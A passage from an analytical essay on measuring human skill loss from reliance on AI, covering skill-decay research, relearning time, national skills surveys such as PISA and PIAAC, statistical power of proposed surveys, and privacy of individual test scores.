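Everyone would summarise new contracts without AI before the trial started and every six months after that. The researchers should pay for good summaries, so that people have a reason to try, and test each person on at least two separate days. A low score on the first day and a normal one on the second would suggest that the person made less effort on the first day. Markers should not know which group a summary came from or when it was written. New staff like Ines would need a separate trial.

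Hospitals could run a larger version. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports on 42 American veterans' facilities where doctors did 35,399 colonoscopies after AI devices arrived. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9%, but the study did not test the doctors with the devices off. Starting from a rate of about 50%, a trial would need roughly 2,400 examinations without AI in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a four-point difference, and more if detection rates vary a lot between doctors. The facilities have enough patients for this. But if AI is responsible for the four-point rise, switching it off for 4,800 people would leave adenomas undetected in about 200 more of them.

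Doctors could avoid most of that harm by taking the test on recorded examinations in which other specialists had already marked every adenoma. They might concentrate harder on a test than in their usual work, so the researchers would still need some results from real patients. One group of doctors would use AI for every patient, and the other would have regular days without it, as van de Sande and colleagues recommend. If scores fell below their starting level only among the doctors who always used AI, and stayed there on a second test day that rewarded accuracy, those doctors would have lost a skill.

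## How fast does a lost skill come back?

When two doctors' unaided scores have fallen by the same amount, one may need an afternoon's practice to get back to normal and the other months of retraining. A single unaided test doesn't measure this time to regain proficiency, which is the practice or retraining a person needs to return to a set standard after disuse.

### Measuring what is left

The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus found a way to do this in the 1880s. Instead of checking how much someone could still remember, Ebbinghaus, in *Memory* (1885), measured how much less time it took to learn the same thing again:

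savings = (original learning time − relearning time) ÷ original learning time

If somebody took 40 hours to learn a skill and needs 10 to relearn it, the savings are (40 − 10) ÷ 40, or 75%. Savings of 0% would mean that relearning the skill takes as long as learning it did the first time.

Ebbinghaus tested himself by memorising lists of 13 nonsense syllables until he could recite them twice without a mistake, then relearning them after intervals of about 20 minutes to 31 days. Relearning took 58% less time than the original learning after 19 minutes, and about a third less after a day. The savings then shrank much more slowly, to a quarter after six days. After a month he could probably have recited very little, but relearning still took a fifth less time. Murre and Dros, in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve* (2015), warn that one person's results may not hold for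 others. Memorising nonsense syllables is also very different from working with contracts.

Researchers now use savings only occasionally, partly because people get better at the relearning procedure itself, according to Murre and Chessa (2022) in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*. Relearning times are also unreliable when the standard is a perfect recitation, though a standard of 80% avoids that. Murre and Chessa want to revive the method, and they prove that if memory grows steadily with study time, savings depend only on the share of the memory that has faded, not on how well the person first learned. Many skills don't grow steadily, though. The first ten hours of practice often teach more than the next ten, which makes savings hard to compare across skills.

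Suppose Tomas and Ines both score 50 on a new test without AI, and clients want more than 55. Tomas originally spent 200 hours learning to summarise contracts, and 10 hours of practice get him back to the standard, so his savings are 95%. Ines has always used AI and scores 50 mainly because she reads carefully. She needs 200 hours to reach the standard. Tomas could be working unaided next week, and Ines in a few months. Ines has no savings figure because she never learned the skill, so an examiner can only record how many hours she needs.

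### How much people lose

Most research measures how much skill people have lost but not how long they take to relearn it. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 178 results from studies that tested people after training and again after a period without practice. It expressed each loss in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores vary. After a loss of one standard deviation, the average person does about as well as someone who ranked 84th out of 100 just after training.

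| Time without practice | Number of results | Average loss (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | 3 | about 0 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | 1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | 1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | 0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | 0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | 1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | 1.03 |
| More than a year | 3 | 1.27 |

The losses don't rise steadily, probably because the rows come from different people doing different tasks. Half of the results are from the first week, and only three are from beyond a year. Arthur and colleagues write that after a year the average person performed at less than 92% of their earlier level, but a loss in standard deviations can't be converted into a percentage of skill. The 92% looks like a percentile, because a loss of 1.4 standard deviations, the figure in their text, would put the average person below about 92% of people who had just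 finished training.

Losses were larger for cognitive tasks (1.15) than for physical ones (0.75), which fits the evidence from pilots. They were also larger when researchers scored accuracy (1.00) rather than speed (0.32). Tasks with a fixed sequence of steps, such as preflight checks, showed smaller losses (0.71) than continuous tasks, such as tracking a target (1.04). Earlier reviewers had expected the opposite, and the flying studies had also suggested it, since procedures faded first in them.

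People lost 2.07 when the second test was in a different setting from the first, and 0.94 when the setting was the same. Only four results involved a different setting, so the difference may be due to chance. If it isn't, Tomas may do worse in the confusion of a real outage than in a quiet examination room.

Later meta-analyses found smaller losses. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* combined 111 results from research relevant to workplace training and found an average loss of 0.38, with no clear linear relationship between the loss and the length of the break. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, collected 1,352 results from 457 sources and estimated that losses grow by 0.08 standard deviations a month for accuracy and 0.06 for speed. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), which covers almost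 the same set of results, found that people lost half of what they had gained from training after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed, and 11 months for tasks scored on both.

The measured loss depends heavily on which tasks are included. Tatel repeated Arthur and colleagues' 1998 analysis using only skills that involve physical movement, and the average loss in accuracy during the first week was 0.13 instead of 1.01. The 1998 analysis had included studies of nonsense syllables, which people forget quickly. But Tatel's definition leaves out skills whose output is purely verbal, so the largest body of evidence on skill decay includes little about summarising contracts or much else that people do with AI.

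Real losses may also be larger than these averages, because people start relearning during the test. Tatel gives the example of a golfer who misses the first putt by more than two feet but lands the next nine close to the hole, so the average score looks fine. The first miss hardly matters in golf, but in cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) the first few compressions may decide whether the patient lives.

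### Evidence on relearning

According to Tatel, the oldest studies of skill retention found that people needed far fewer attempts to regain their old level than they had needed to reach it. L. B. Hill, who helped run one of these studies in 1913, returned to typing decades later and published a final paper on relearning it at eighty.

Evidence from medicine and the armed forces is more worrying, but it mostly concerns skill loss rather than recovery. Tatel cites a study in which only 5% of medical students passed a test of first aid and basic life support two years after they first qualified. Surgical trainees who returned from research posts felt that their technical skills had slipped, and their supervisors agreed. In a military study, soldiers who had not practiced forgot procedures such as operating a tank's missile launcher, and simple refresher exercises often failed to restore their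 skills. These findings show that people need retraining, but not how many hours a hospital or an army should set aside for it.

People need less retraining if they overlearn a skill, which means continuing to practise after first reaching the standard. Murre and Chessa reprint an experiment in which Ebbinghaus needed about 32 repetitions to learn a set of lists. Relearning them the next day took 863 seconds when he had stopped at 32 repetitions and 454 seconds when he had gone on to 64. Arthur and colleagues cite a similar benefit for taking apart and reassembling a machine gun, though too few of their own studies varied overlearning for them to estimate its effect well. A firm that trains new staff to summarise contracts by hand before giving them AI should therefore probably keep them practising after they first pass.

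Spaced refreshers also help. In Tatel's analysis, people's accuracy declined more slowly if they had occasional chances to perform during the break, even just an earlier test. In a 2019 trial by Anderson and colleagues, hospital staff practised CPR at different intervals for a year. At the end, 58% of those who practised monthly performed it excellently, compared with 15% of those who practised once a year.

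### Decay equations and floors

To decide when a refresher is due, planners sometimes use an equation for how skill fades. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, uses the simplest one for airline pilots:

*S*(*t*) = *S*₀e^(−*λt*)

*S*₀ is the starting skill, *t* is the number of months without practice, and *λ* is the rate of decay. Leonidov calculates that pilots must practise cognitive skills every 1.3 months to stay above 80% of their trained level. This assumes that they lose half of those skills in four months, but the article gives the loss as about 30%, which would make the interval 2.5 months. Leonidov attributes the 30% to Casner and colleagues, who tested their Boeing 747 pilots only once and so could not have measured a four-month decline. The recommended schedule doesn't follow from the equation either, since its basic simulator sessions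 are three months apart and cognitive skill would drop to 59% in that time at Leonidov's assumed rate.

The equation also implies that skill eventually falls to nothing. That seems wrong for most adults, who can still ride a bicycle badly after twenty years. A decay equation with a floor *F* allows for this:

*S*(*t*) = *F* + (*S*₀ − *F*)e^(−*λt*)

Tomas scored 60 alone at first and 45 two years later. Both equations can fit those two scores, but they give very different predictions for later years:

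| Years of disuse | No floor | Floor of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 52 | 50 |
| 2 | 45 | 45 |
| 5 | 29 | 41 |
| 10 | 14 | 40 |

Two tests can't show which column Tomas is in, but a third test after five years probably would. Ebbinghaus's results look more like the column with a floor, because the savings levelled off. The formula he fitted to them has no floor, but it falls so slowly that, extrapolated from 31 days of data, it gives savings of about 17% after a year and 15% after ten.

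Tomas could not use even an accurate decay equation to predict how long he needs to recover the skill, because people with the same score can need very different amounts of practice.

### A predicted point of no return

A much more pessimistic forecast comes from Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*. They argue that once AI becomes good enough, people delegate so much to it that their own ability collapses and practically never comes back. Their main equation is

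change in *H* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*

*H* is human capability, from 0 to 1, and *D* is the share of tasks that people delegate. People learn at rate *α* from the tasks they still do and forget at rate *β* because of the tasks they delegate. The small number *ε* lets people learn even from zero capability. In a second equation, people delegate more when AI is better than they are or when others are delegating. In simulations of 100 people, average capability settled at 0.59 when the AI's capability was 0.85, but at 0.16 when it was 0.90. Park and colleagues place the threshold at about 0.85. Using benchmark and exam scores, they rate GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 0.86.

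The researchers estimated forgetting rates from four fields:

| Field | Decline they used | What the original study found |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics lessons | 17% in 4 sessions | A gap between students who had used AI and students who had not |
| Colonoscopy | 21% in 12 weeks | A fall in detection that may have had other causes |
| Satellite navigation | 30% in 36 months | A correlation of −0.68 among 13 drivers |
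| Aviation | 38% in 240 months | The share of pilots who failed a task |

None of these is a reliable measure of forgetting. The students may have learned less in the first place, and a correlation doesn't establish a 30% loss.

The aviation figure seems to come from a single navigation error. Six of Casner's 16 pilots, or 38%, failed to fly the published heading after abandoning a landing. Park and colleagues treat this as a 38% loss of capability, on the untested assumption that nearly all the pilots could once do it. Between one and seven pilots made each of the other navigation errors in the same session, so choosing a different error could have put the estimated forgetting rate anywhere from about 0.0003 to 0.0024 a month.

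The threshold hardly depends on these estimates. The simulations use a forgetting rate of 0.03 per step, and the researchers also tried values from 0.01 to 0.10, a range that excludes their own estimate for aviation (0.002). The four estimates are in different units: one is per session, one per week and two per month. Park and colleagues fit their model closely to school mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, but they use internet adoption to represent delegation. They acknowledge that this cannot establish a cause, and that the threshold is only a hypothesis until long-term studies test it.

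The equation behind the claim that the loss is irreversible also assumes that the speed of learning depends only on a person's present capability, so Tomas and Ines would recover equally fast from the same score. This rules out savings, but people in the early experiments relearned much faster than they had first learned.

The paper's supplement also has an arithmetic error. It puts the time to go from zero to half of full capability at about 2,000 steps, but solving the equation with the same settings (*α* = 0.05, *ε* = 0.01) gives about 92, because learning speeds up as capability grows. The main text's figure, 77.8, is close to that. The steps have no fixed length, but if each is a week, 92 steps is less than two years. Park and colleagues, however, write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries to recover.

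A more useful result is that recovery time falls from 77.8 steps to 28 when they raise *ε* from 0.01 to 0.25. They interpret a higher *ε* as better training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships. Recovery plausibly depends heavily on these, particularly when a whole organisation has lost a skill.

### When an organisation has to relearn

Tomas can practise on old contracts and compare his summaries with the ones he wrote years ago. A firm that has used AI for a decade may have no summaries written without AI to compare with, and nobody left who could mark new ones. Frimpong (2026) argues in *AI Debris* that organisations wrongly expect human ability to return by itself once they remove an AI system. They may lack skilled staff and have lost the unwritten knowledge those staff had.

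Frimpong cites a 2018 case study by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of a firm that stopped using its accounting software for fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. Employees had gradually lost the ability to do the work themselves, which became obvious only when the software was gone. The study also describes how the firm recovered, so it is better evidence of a difficult recovery than of a permanent loss.

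Such accounts are rare because organisations have little reason to publish what happens after they withdraw a system. Amazon abandoned an experimental tool for rating job applicants after finding that it penalised women. Frimpong says there is no independently verified account of how the tool affected recruiters' judgement afterwards.

A shortage of teachers can delay recovery even when each person needs only a little help. Suppose 300 people in a profession each need 10 hours of supervised practice to regain a skill, and only two people can still teach it, for 30 hours a week each. One-to-one teaching would take 50 weeks. Classes of ten would take five weeks, if the skill can be taught that way. If both teachers have retired, the profession would first have to train new ones using books, old files or help from colleagues abroad. Someone who assessed each person separately would find that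 each needed 10 hours of practice, but could easily overlook the wait for a teacher.

### Recency rules

Regulators usually require recent practice instead of measuring how fast a skill comes back. To fly on instruments, for example in cloud, an American pilot must have flown at least six instrument approaches and practised holding patterns and course tracking in the past six months. A pilot who falls behind has another six months to catch up, in a simulator or with a safety pilot on board. After that, the pilot must pass a proficiency check. Minimum shift requirements for nuclear reactor operators work in a similar way.

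These rules are crude because they count practice instead of measuring skill. Six approaches flown badly count as much as six flown well, and the six-month limit is the same for a captain with 17,000 hours as for someone who qualified last year, though the captain has overlearned the skill far more. Skill also doesn't drop suddenly at six months. In Tatel's data, the average loss in accuracy by then is about 0.7 standard deviations, and it grows by roughly the same amount in the seventh month as in the sixth.

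But recency rules are cheap and easy to check, and the instrument rule eventually leads to a test. A law firm could similarly require an unaided summary from anyone who hasn't written one for six months. It would have to guess the interval at first and adjust it once it had results.

### Timing the recovery

Measuring time to regain proficiency directly takes longer than an ordinary test, but it isn't complicated. For contract summaries, an examiner could do it like this:

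1. Give the person a new contract and no AI, and record the score before they have had any chance to warm up.
2. Let them practise in two-hour blocks, with only the teachers and materials they would have if the AI were really gone.
3. After each block, have them summarise another new contract of similar difficulty. The marker should not know how long they have practised.
4. Stop when they have beaten the standard twice in a row, on different days.
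5. Record anyone who hasn't managed it after 40 hours as needing "more than 40", so that the slowest people stay in the results.
6. Test them again a month later to see whether the skill has lasted.

Suppose Tomas scores 50 at the start and then 52, 54, 57, 54, 58 and 59 after successive two-hour blocks. He first beats 55 after six hours, but drops back below it on the next test. He first beats it twice in a row with the scores of 58 and 59, so his regain time is 10 hours, confirmed at 12. An examiner who stopped at the first pass would have recorded six hours.

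A firm shouldn't test the same people every year, because the practice would keep their skill fresh and their results would overstate everyone else's. It could test a different random group each time. To work out savings as well, it would need to know how long people originally took to learn the skill, which few firms record. The time newcomers take now could serve as a rough substitute.

Whether 10 hours is quick enough depends on how long the work can wait:

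days to recover = hours of practice needed ÷ hours available for practice each day

| Person and situation | Practice needed | Available each day | Days to recover | Days the work can wait | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomas, summary due today | 10 hours | 5 hours | 2 | 0 | No |
| Tomas, clients will wait a week | 10 hours | 5 hours | 2 | 5 | Yes |
| Ines, clients will wait a week | 200 hours | 5 hours | 40 | 5 | No |
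| Someone with a tax return due in three months | 12 hours | 1 hour | 12 | 60 | Yes |
| Nurse whose patient's heart has stopped | 1 hour | Not applicable | Not applicable | 0 | No |

The nurse is closer to the standard than anyone else in the table, but most needs regular refreshers. Tomas has no fallback capability for a summary due today, but he has it if his clients can wait two days. He could therefore let the skill fade, as long as he has a second AI account for short outages and keeps his old summaries to practise with. Ines can't make the same choice, because if she lost all AI for 60 working days, she would spend the first 40 learning.

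All of this assumes that people recover as fast in a real emergency as in an exercise. They might be slower, because they would be anxious, short of time and competing for the same few teachers, or faster, because their income would depend on it. A firm could test this by timing the recovery of 60 employees in an exercise, then letting them use AI again until their unaided scores slipped. It would then switch the AI off for a month without announcing the date, have a second reader check every summary before it reached a client, and record the day each employee's real work met the standard again. Timing recovery would be worth the trouble if, among employees who began the month with the same low score, those who recovered fastest in the exercise were also the first to produce acceptable summaries.

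## Can a population's unaided competence be recorded?

A firm can put 60 employees through an exercise and see how each copes without AI. A government that wanted to know this about its whole population would have to test a sample of people or ask them how well they would cope. Asking costs far less, but people's answers are a poor guide to what they can do.

### Why asking people is not enough

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave 246 Americans 20 reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), with ChatGPT open beside each one. On average, participants solved 13 and thought they had solved 16.5. They guessed they would have solved 11.6 without AI. Nobody tested that guess, but an earlier sample of 3,543 people who did the same problems unaided averaged 9.5. Participants therefore overestimated their scores by about 3.5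 points with AI and, if the two groups were equally able, by about 2 points without it.

Dolan (2025), in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, describes a second experiment by the same team, with 452 people split into a group with AI and a group without. Everyone could earn a bonus for guessing their own score correctly. The people with AI still overestimated their scores, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the error.

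A fixed statistical adjustment can't correct for overconfidence, because people sometimes underestimate themselves instead. In an experiment with 704 people, *Designing Against Deskilling* found that every group underestimated its score on a six-question final test. People who had never had AI guessed 0.93 points too low on average, and people with an ordinary AI assistant guessed 0.53 too low, though this difference could be due to chance.

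The error in people's estimates of their own ability may also change as they use AI more. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) cites research linking heavy or unreflective AI use to poorer self-monitoring. If people's average score fell from 50 to 45 over four years but their average estimate stayed at 55, a survey of those estimates would show no change.

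Surveys of workers may not show whether their unaided ability has declined. In one survey of 299 employees at British organisations that had introduced AI, daily users reported more difficulty working independently than people who used it less. The survey did not test whether anyone's ability had declined, so the daily users may have become worse at working alone, or merely noticed how much slower it is.

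*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) compared confidence with correct answers in three rounds over six months at a German institute of technology. On the hardest of four mathematical problems, 11 of 23 people were right, and confidence in the solution was about 35 percentage points higher than accuracy. But participants could use ChatGPT, so the study did not measure unaided ability. Only those who had used it rated their confidence, so the confidence and accuracy figures may describe different people. The rounds had 21, 36 and 23 volunteers, some of whom joined or left between rounds, so a change in results could reflect who took part.

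### Tests people already take without AI

Examiners have been testing large numbers of people under supervision for decades, usually for reasons unrelated to AI. These are some of the longest-running records:

| Test | Who takes it | How often | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC) | A sample of adults aged 16 to 65 | About every ten years so far | Literacy, numeracy, problem solving |
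| PISA | A sample of 15-year-olds in school | Every three or four years | Reading, mathematics, science |
| NAEP long-term trend | A sample of American schoolchildren | At irregular intervals | Reading, mathematics |
| American bar examination | Law graduates who want to practise | Twice a year | Law |

PIAAC comes closest to a record of what adults can do unaided. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs it. The latest round covered about 160,000 people in 31 countries, according to the OECD's *Adult skills in literacy and numeracy declining or stagnating* (2024). People take the test at home on a tablet while a trained interviewer supervises, so it would be hard to consult a chatbot unnoticed.

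Twenty-seven countries took part in both rounds, which were 11 years apart in most of them. The OECD's *How adults' proficiency in key information-processing skills has changed* reports that literacy fell in 11 of these countries, rose in 2 and stayed about the same in 14. Numeracy rose in 8 and fell in 7. AI can't have caused these declines, because the second round took place in 2022 and 2023, when hardly anyone had used a chatbot for more than a few months.

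That timing makes PIAAC a valuable baseline, perhaps the best any country will have. But if the next round also takes a decade, the first comparison won't arrive until the 2030s. The baseline is also low, with almost one adult in three having low basic skills in the second round, according to the OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* Many of these people would have struggled with a contract before AI existed, so it would be wrong to count them later as having lost a fallback.

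The OECD's school test, PISA, is more frequent. In 2025, 760,000 students took it, representing about 33 million 15-year-olds, according to the OECD's *International launch of PISA 2025* (2026). Most students took the previous test, in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, but that timing alone doesn't show that AI caused any change in scores. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* reports that across its member countries, reading scores fell by 14 points between the two tests, mathematics scores fell by 9, and science scores did not change. Students this age gain about 20 points in a year of school.

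The earlier results make AI a much less convincing explanation. Reading scores peaked around 2012 and have fallen since. They dropped 28 points between 2015 and 2025, according to the OECD (2026), and half of that loss came before 2022. Mathematics lost 22 points over the same decade, 13 of them before 2022. Mathematics scores had been fairly stable until 2018, so nearly all of those 13 points were lost in the next four years, at about 3 points a year, the same rate as after 2022. Only reading clearly fell faster after ChatGPT appeared, and anyone who blames AI for that would have to explain why science did not fall too.

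Differences between countries don't support the case against AI either. Sawchuk notes that British students read as well as they had three years earlier, though they presumably have as much access to ChatGPT as students elsewhere (*Reading Ability Craters on PISA International Exam*, 2026). The OECD lists many other possible causes of the decline, including disrupted classrooms, absence from school, screen time and less reading for pleasure.

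About 46% of students in OECD countries use a chatbot at least weekly to help them learn, according to the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*. The German broadcaster DW reports that students who used chatbots scored lower in science on average. As with GPS, weaker students may have had more reason to use the tool.

National school tests are useful when they have kept the same questions for a long time. The American NAEP long-term trend assessment, which dates from the early 1970s, most recently tested more than 30,000 students between October 2024 and March 2025. Scores for 13-year-olds were still below their 2020 level but had not changed significantly since 2023, according to IBTimes UK's *Federal Test Data Shows US Students Are Still Behind Pre-Pandemic Levels*. This is mild evidence against rapid harm from chatbots, but the test can't rule out that scores would have recovered from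 the pandemic by now without AI.

### What licensing examinations can record

Licensing examinations might seem a better guide to Tomas's skill than a reading test, because they test work that people are paid for. The multiple-choice part of the American bar examination reuses questions to keep scores comparable, and the average score was about 142 out of 200 in both July 2024 and July 2025.

A steady average among candidates is weak evidence about lawyers' skills, and weaker evidence about everyone else's. Candidates choose to enter the profession, spend weeks studying for the test, and normally never take it again. A lawyer who passed in 2015 and has left every contract to AI since 2024 does not appear in the new results. The examination could show that Tomas once had a skill, which would help to tell him apart from Ines, but not that he has since lost it. Examiners also change what they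 test. Several American states planned to replace the current bar examination with a new one from July 2026, which would break the series at a time when a long one would be useful.

Some examining bodies have had to deal with candidates who secretly use AI while taking exams at home. In December 2025, the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants announced that from March 2026 it would allow remote exams only in exceptional circumstances. The council that runs the LSAT decided to bring most candidates back to test centres from August 2026. Some American universities have returned to handwritten exams.

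These changes make the new scores more trustworthy but harder to compare with the old ones. Suppose candidates would average 60 without AI, but one in ten secretly uses it at home and gains 30 marks. The average is then 63. When everyone moves to a supervised hall, it falls to 60, and a newspaper might well report that candidates have become worse. Switching to paper can also lower scores, because people who rarely write by hand may run out of time.

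### When scores move and ability does not

People who have nothing to gain from a test may not try very hard. In most countries, students reported making less effort on PISA in 2025 than in 2022 or 2018. They also answered quickly and wrongly more often. The OECD's chapter on performance gives the share of hasty readers as almost 7% in 2018 and 11% in 2025, but the OECD's summary of the results gives 9% for 2025.

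Other signs suggest that students were still trying. The OECD's *Trends in reading scores over three PISA cycles* compares students who took the reading test in the first hour with those who took it in the second. The decline in scores was more often larger in the first hour, whereas shorter concentration should have made it larger in the second. Students were also slightly less likely to tick the same box throughout a questionnaire. Low effort probably explains some of the fall in reading scores, but there is no good estimate of how much.

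Survey results can also mislead because of who takes part or how they answer. The OECD published American PISA results for 2025 with a warning that incomplete responses from schools might have biased them in either direction, according to Chalkbeat's *PISA results 2025 show US gaining as other countries decline* (2026). In Catalonia, schools excluded so many students that the region's results are not comparable with those of earlier years, according to Catalan News' *Incident in PISA tests mean Catalan results not comparable with other territories* (2026). Poland's literacy score in PIAAC fell by 31 points, the largest drop of any country, but the OECD urges caution because many Polish respondents answered in unusual ways.

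A test's content also has to change as daily life changes. PIAAC's literacy questions now include more websites and texts with several sources. In the first round, about a quarter of people answered on paper, but in the second everyone used a tablet. The OECD also replaced the old problem-solving test with one that measures something different, so the new scores can't be compared with the old ones.

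To compare one round with the next, researchers repeat some questions. If people answer the repeated questions as well as before but do worse on the new ones, the new questions are probably harder, and the researchers adjust the scale accordingly. This adjustment depends on which questions they repeat. A repeated question about a train timetable may become harder because few people still read timetables, and another may become easier because a teacher has put it online.

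The resulting uncertainty is the linking error. If the difficulty of single questions drifts by about 12 points in one direction or the other, independently of each other, and the researchers repeat 36 questions, then roughly

linking error = 12 ÷ √36 = 2 points

Halving it would take 144 repeated questions. Keeping that many secret for years would be difficult, particularly if someone photographs them and they end up in the training data for new AI models.

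### The same person with and without AI

None of these tests measures the assistance gap, because nobody takes them a second time with AI. A new survey could fill this hole. Interviewers would visit a random sample of adults and give each person two matched sets of tasks, one with AI and one without. They would assign the sets and the order at random, which makes four groups. The last column gives invented scores for the half done without AI:

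| Group | First | Second | Score without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set A without AI | Set B with AI | 244 |
| 2 | Set A with AI | Set B without AI | 240 |
| 3 | Set B without AI | Set A with AI | 250 |
| 4 | Set B with AI | Set A without AI | 234 |

In this example, set A is 6 points harder than set B, and people score 10 points lower just after losing AI, a slump like the one Liu and colleagues may have found. The difference between the sets matters little because equal numbers of people take each one unaided. The slump is a bigger problem because it lowers the average of all four groups to 242, while people who have not just used AI average 247.

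The survey should therefore report results for the two orders separately. Groups 1 and 3 show what people can do when they start fresh, and groups 2 and 4 show what they can do in the first hour of an outage. Using the same order for everyone would measure only one of these. Interviewers could return a week later for the second session to avoid the slump, but some people would refuse a second visit.

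The half with AI is harder to design. A good AI system could probably answer nearly every PIAAC question, so anyone willing to copy would get close to full marks, and the gap would mostly measure how far people's unaided scores fell short of the maximum. Longer tasks would leave more for the person to do, such as deciding which of three leases suits a family whose circumstances the interviewer describes. People should also have the kind of AI they normally use, because an unfamiliar system would make their assisted scores too low.

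Better tools will also raise assisted scores between rounds. Researchers could measure this effect by giving some participants the same open-weight model in every round, since no company could withdraw it.

The interviewers would return about every four years to retest half of the earlier sample and test an equal number of new people. PIAAC instead draws a new sample each round and compares people from the same birth group, such as those born in the 1970s, at two ages. In nearly half the countries, older groups lost more than 20 points in literacy by this comparison. But emigration, immigration and refusals change who is in a birth group, and the comparison cannot show which individuals declined.

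Retesting the same people would let researchers tell cases like Tomas's from cases like Ines's. If the average fell because adults who once did well now scored lower, the cause would be deskilling or ageing, and comparing heavy and light AI users of the same age would help separate the two. If the retested adults held steady but each new group of 20-year-olds started lower, never-skilling would be the more likely explanation. The retested half might do better simply because they had seen such a test before, though after four years they may remember little of it. Comparing their scores with those of the new half would show whether that had happened.

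### How small a change it could detect

Suppose that individual scores have a standard deviation of 50 points and that 5,000 people take part. Interviewers save on travel by visiting people who live near each other, and neighbours tend to be alike, so 5,000 people visited this way may provide only as much information as 2,500 chosen separately. Statisticians call this a design effect of 2. The standard error of each round's average is then

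50 × √(2 ÷ 5,000) = 1 point

To have an 80% chance of detecting a change between two rounds, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the change must be about 2.8 times its own standard error. With new people in each round, that is

2.8 × √(1² + 1²) ≈ 4 points

and with a linking error of 2 points it becomes

2.8 × √(1² + 1² + 2²) ≈ 7 points

A government that wanted more precision might be inclined to test more people, but this would be a waste of money if the linking error stayed the same:

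| Design | Smallest detectable change, no linking error | With a linking error of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 new people each round | 4.0 | 6.9 |
| 50,000 new people each round | 1.3 | 5.7 |
| 5,000 people, half of them retested | 3.2 | 6.4 |

The last row assumes a correlation of 0.7 between a person's scores in the two rounds. Testing ten times as many people lowers the detectable change by barely a point once the linking error is included. Quadrupling the number of repeated questions would lower it to just under 5 points with the original 5,000 people, and would almost certainly cost less than interviewing 45,000 more people.

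Changes in the assistance gap are easier to detect, because the two sets of tasks use the same scale. If a faulty link raises everyone's scores by 2 points, it does so both with and without AI, so the gap doesn't change. If the correlation between a person's two scores is 0.6, a survey of 5,000 new people each round could detect a change of about 3.5 points in the gap. The gap is a useful measure only if people don't all score near the maximum with AI. The survey would still need a good link for the unaided scores, because the gap can widen when only the tools improve, as Ruth's did.

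Seven points is 0.14 standard deviations, which would be a small loss for one person but a large one for a whole country. Serious losses in part of the population could have little effect on the national average. If a fifth of adults lost 20 points each and nobody else changed, the average would fall by only 4. The survey should therefore include extra people from the occupations that use AI most, and weight them down in the national figure. It should also report how many people have fallback capability for each task.

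These calculations cover only random error. If the people who depend most on AI refuse the test out of embarrassment, the results would be biased even with a million interviews.

### Samples of real work

A household survey can set a few tasks that most adults understand, but it can't test an engineer on bridge designs or Tomas on 40-page supply contracts. Employers could test these skills by occasionally having staff do a sample of their ordinary work without AI. For example, a firm with 300 people who work on contracts would pick 60 of them at random every quarter, give each a randomly chosen contract and ask for a summary without AI. The client would still receive the usual AI-assisted version, so the exercise would not harm anyone outside the firm. Someone who did not know which summaries were unaided would mark both versions.

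If each contract summary takes two hours, 240 summaries a year would take 480 hours and cost 19,200 dollars at 40 dollars an hour. If marks vary by about 12 points from person to person, the average for each quarter's 60 summaries would be accurate to within about 3 points. Random selection matters because managers would otherwise be tempted to choose their best people or the easiest contracts.

Such samples would usefully supplement a national survey but could not replace it. Firms that agreed to take part would probably be those already worried about skill. Freelancers, unemployed people and pensioners would be missing, though they also write applications and read tenancy agreements. Staff turnover could also raise a firm's average without anyone having improved, for example if the weakest people lost their jobs.

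### Who sees the scores

Tomas has good reason to be wary of a test that his employer organises. A manager who learned that he scores 80 with AI and 45 without it might choose him first for redundancy, or argue that his pay should fall because the software does most of the work. Either would be unfair if the firm had told him to use AI for every contract and never given him time to practise without it.

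A survey meant to protect people's exit options could weaken them if an AI company misused the same figures. The company could use a list of people with low unaided scores to decide whom to charge more, with little risk of losing them as customers.

Employers should therefore never receive individual scores. A national statistics office or a university could collect them, keep names in a separate file, and give each firm only its average. In a small group, even an average can reveal someone's score. If a team of three averages 52 and two of its members tell each other that they scored 60 and 51, they can work out that the third scored 45. A minimum group size of 30 or so would make this much harder.

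Retesting the same people makes privacy harder to protect, because researchers must keep their names after the interview to find them again in four years. Researchers could keep the list under a law that forbids its use for hiring, pay, dismissal, insurance or benefits, and delete each person's name when that person leaves the study. Employees' consent is not enough by itself, since few people feel free to refuse a request from their boss.

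Keeping scores from employers would also make the record more accurate. If promotion depended on the unaided test, people would cram for it, and their scores would overstate what they can normally do without AI. But people tend not to try hard on a test with no consequences. Paying participants a modest sum for each correct answer seems the best compromise, since it would motivate them without giving anyone a reason to fear the result.

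The results could still be misused even with perfect privacy. A minister could cite a low national average as proof that people can't be trusted without AI, or a high one as a reason to cut adult education. Publishing the questions, response rate and margin of error with the average would at least let others check such claims.

### A pilot survey

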